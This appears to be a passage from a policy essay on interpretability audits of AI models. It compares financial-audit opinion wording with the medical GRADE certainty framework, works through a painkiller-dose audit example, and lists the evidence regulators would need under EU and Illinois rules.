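Medicine has another way to express confidence. Lan and colleagues cite GRADE, a framework that methodologists and clinicians created for judging medical evidence, as a precedent for standards in interpretability. GRADE has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons, each of which has a counterpart in a model audit:

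- **Risk of bias:** the people searching the copies knew which ones contained planted doses.
- **Inconsistency:** two tools, or two ways of planting doses, gave very different detection rates.
- **Indirectness:** the evidence concerns planted errors or English prompts, while the claim concerns natural errors or all languages.
- **Imprecision:** the sample is too small to exclude an error rate that matters.
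- **Publication bias:** the developer ran several searches and submitted only the clean one.

GRADE has no official starting level for a component-level audit. An audit could reasonably start at high if it checks a random sample with a tool that has been tested blind on planted errors. The rating for "fewer than 50 wrong doses" would then drop to moderate for indirectness, because nobody knows how well the tool detects natural errors. The rating for "fewer than ten" would drop one level further, to low, for imprecision. The rating for "none" would be very low, because the audit would probably miss a single wrong dose.

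Reviewers who use GRADE often match their verbs to the rating, with "probably" for moderate certainty and "may" for low. The two approaches would permit these statements:

| Claim about the 10,000 listed doses | Financial audit | GRADE |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 50 are wrong | "In our opinion, the model stores fewer than 50 wrong doses from the list." | "The model probably stores fewer than 50 wrong doses from the list." |
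| Fewer than ten are wrong | "Nothing has come to our attention to suggest ten or more wrong doses." | "The model may store fewer than ten wrong doses from the list." |
| None is wrong | "We checked 2,000 doses and flagged none." | "It is very uncertain whether the model stores any wrong dose from the list." |

Neither approach would permit "no dangerous dosing claims found" without more detail, and neither would support any statement about doses missing from the list.

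The financial model is more useful before an audit, because under it auditors must decide how large an error matters and how much searching that requires. A named auditor also signs the opinion, as the Illinois law requires. GRADE is more useful to a regulator reading the result, because the reasons for a low rating show which evidence is missing. If the problem is indirectness, a test on known natural errors would help, but more planted doses of the same kind wouldn't. GRADE also makes it natural to rate each claim separately. *EvalSafetyGap* supports this practice, noting that a study can be strong evidence that an intervention works but weak evidence that the result carries over to other models.

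### What a regulator would need to see

To check either kind of statement, a regulator needs six things from the auditors. In the painkiller audit, they could report them like this:

| Item | Entry for the painkiller audit |
|---|---|
| Target list | 10,000 dosing statements, with the drug label, edition and patient age group used to judge each one |
| Sampling frame | How the auditors compiled the list, how they drew the 2,000, and what they left out, such as foreign brand names |
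| Detection rate on planted positives | 48 of 60, broken down by planting method and by how plausible each wrong dose was |
| False alarms | None on 60 correct planted doses |
| Access | The model version, the layers and weights the auditors could inspect, the time they had, and any limits the developer set |
| Expiry conditions | Further training, new tools or languages, or a better method that catches planted doses this one missed |

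The detection rate needs a margin of error, because with 48 hits out of 60, the true sensitivity on such plants could be as low as about 70%. Lan and colleagues recommend several checks that would make these entries more credible, including measuring how often a feature fails to activate when its concept is present, running the method on random models to see whether it still "finds" something, and reporting unfavourable cases. They also warn against treating such guidelines as a definitive checklist, because a study can pass every item and still be wrong.

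Regulators could obtain much of this information under existing rules. The EU Code requires providers to describe how they ran and scored each relevant evaluation and to include at least five random samples of its inputs and outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. In Illinois, the auditor's report must describe the audit's methodology and the information reviewed. An auditor could include the detection rate in that report, although a developer may redact trade secrets from the published copy.

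Expiry conditions have the firmest basis in the EU rules. A provider must update its Model Report when it has reason to believe that the report's justification has been materially undermined, for instance by further training, a serious incident or a marked improvement in evaluation methods. It must generally update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. Exceptions apply if the model's abilities and tendencies have not changed, a more capable model is due within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer.
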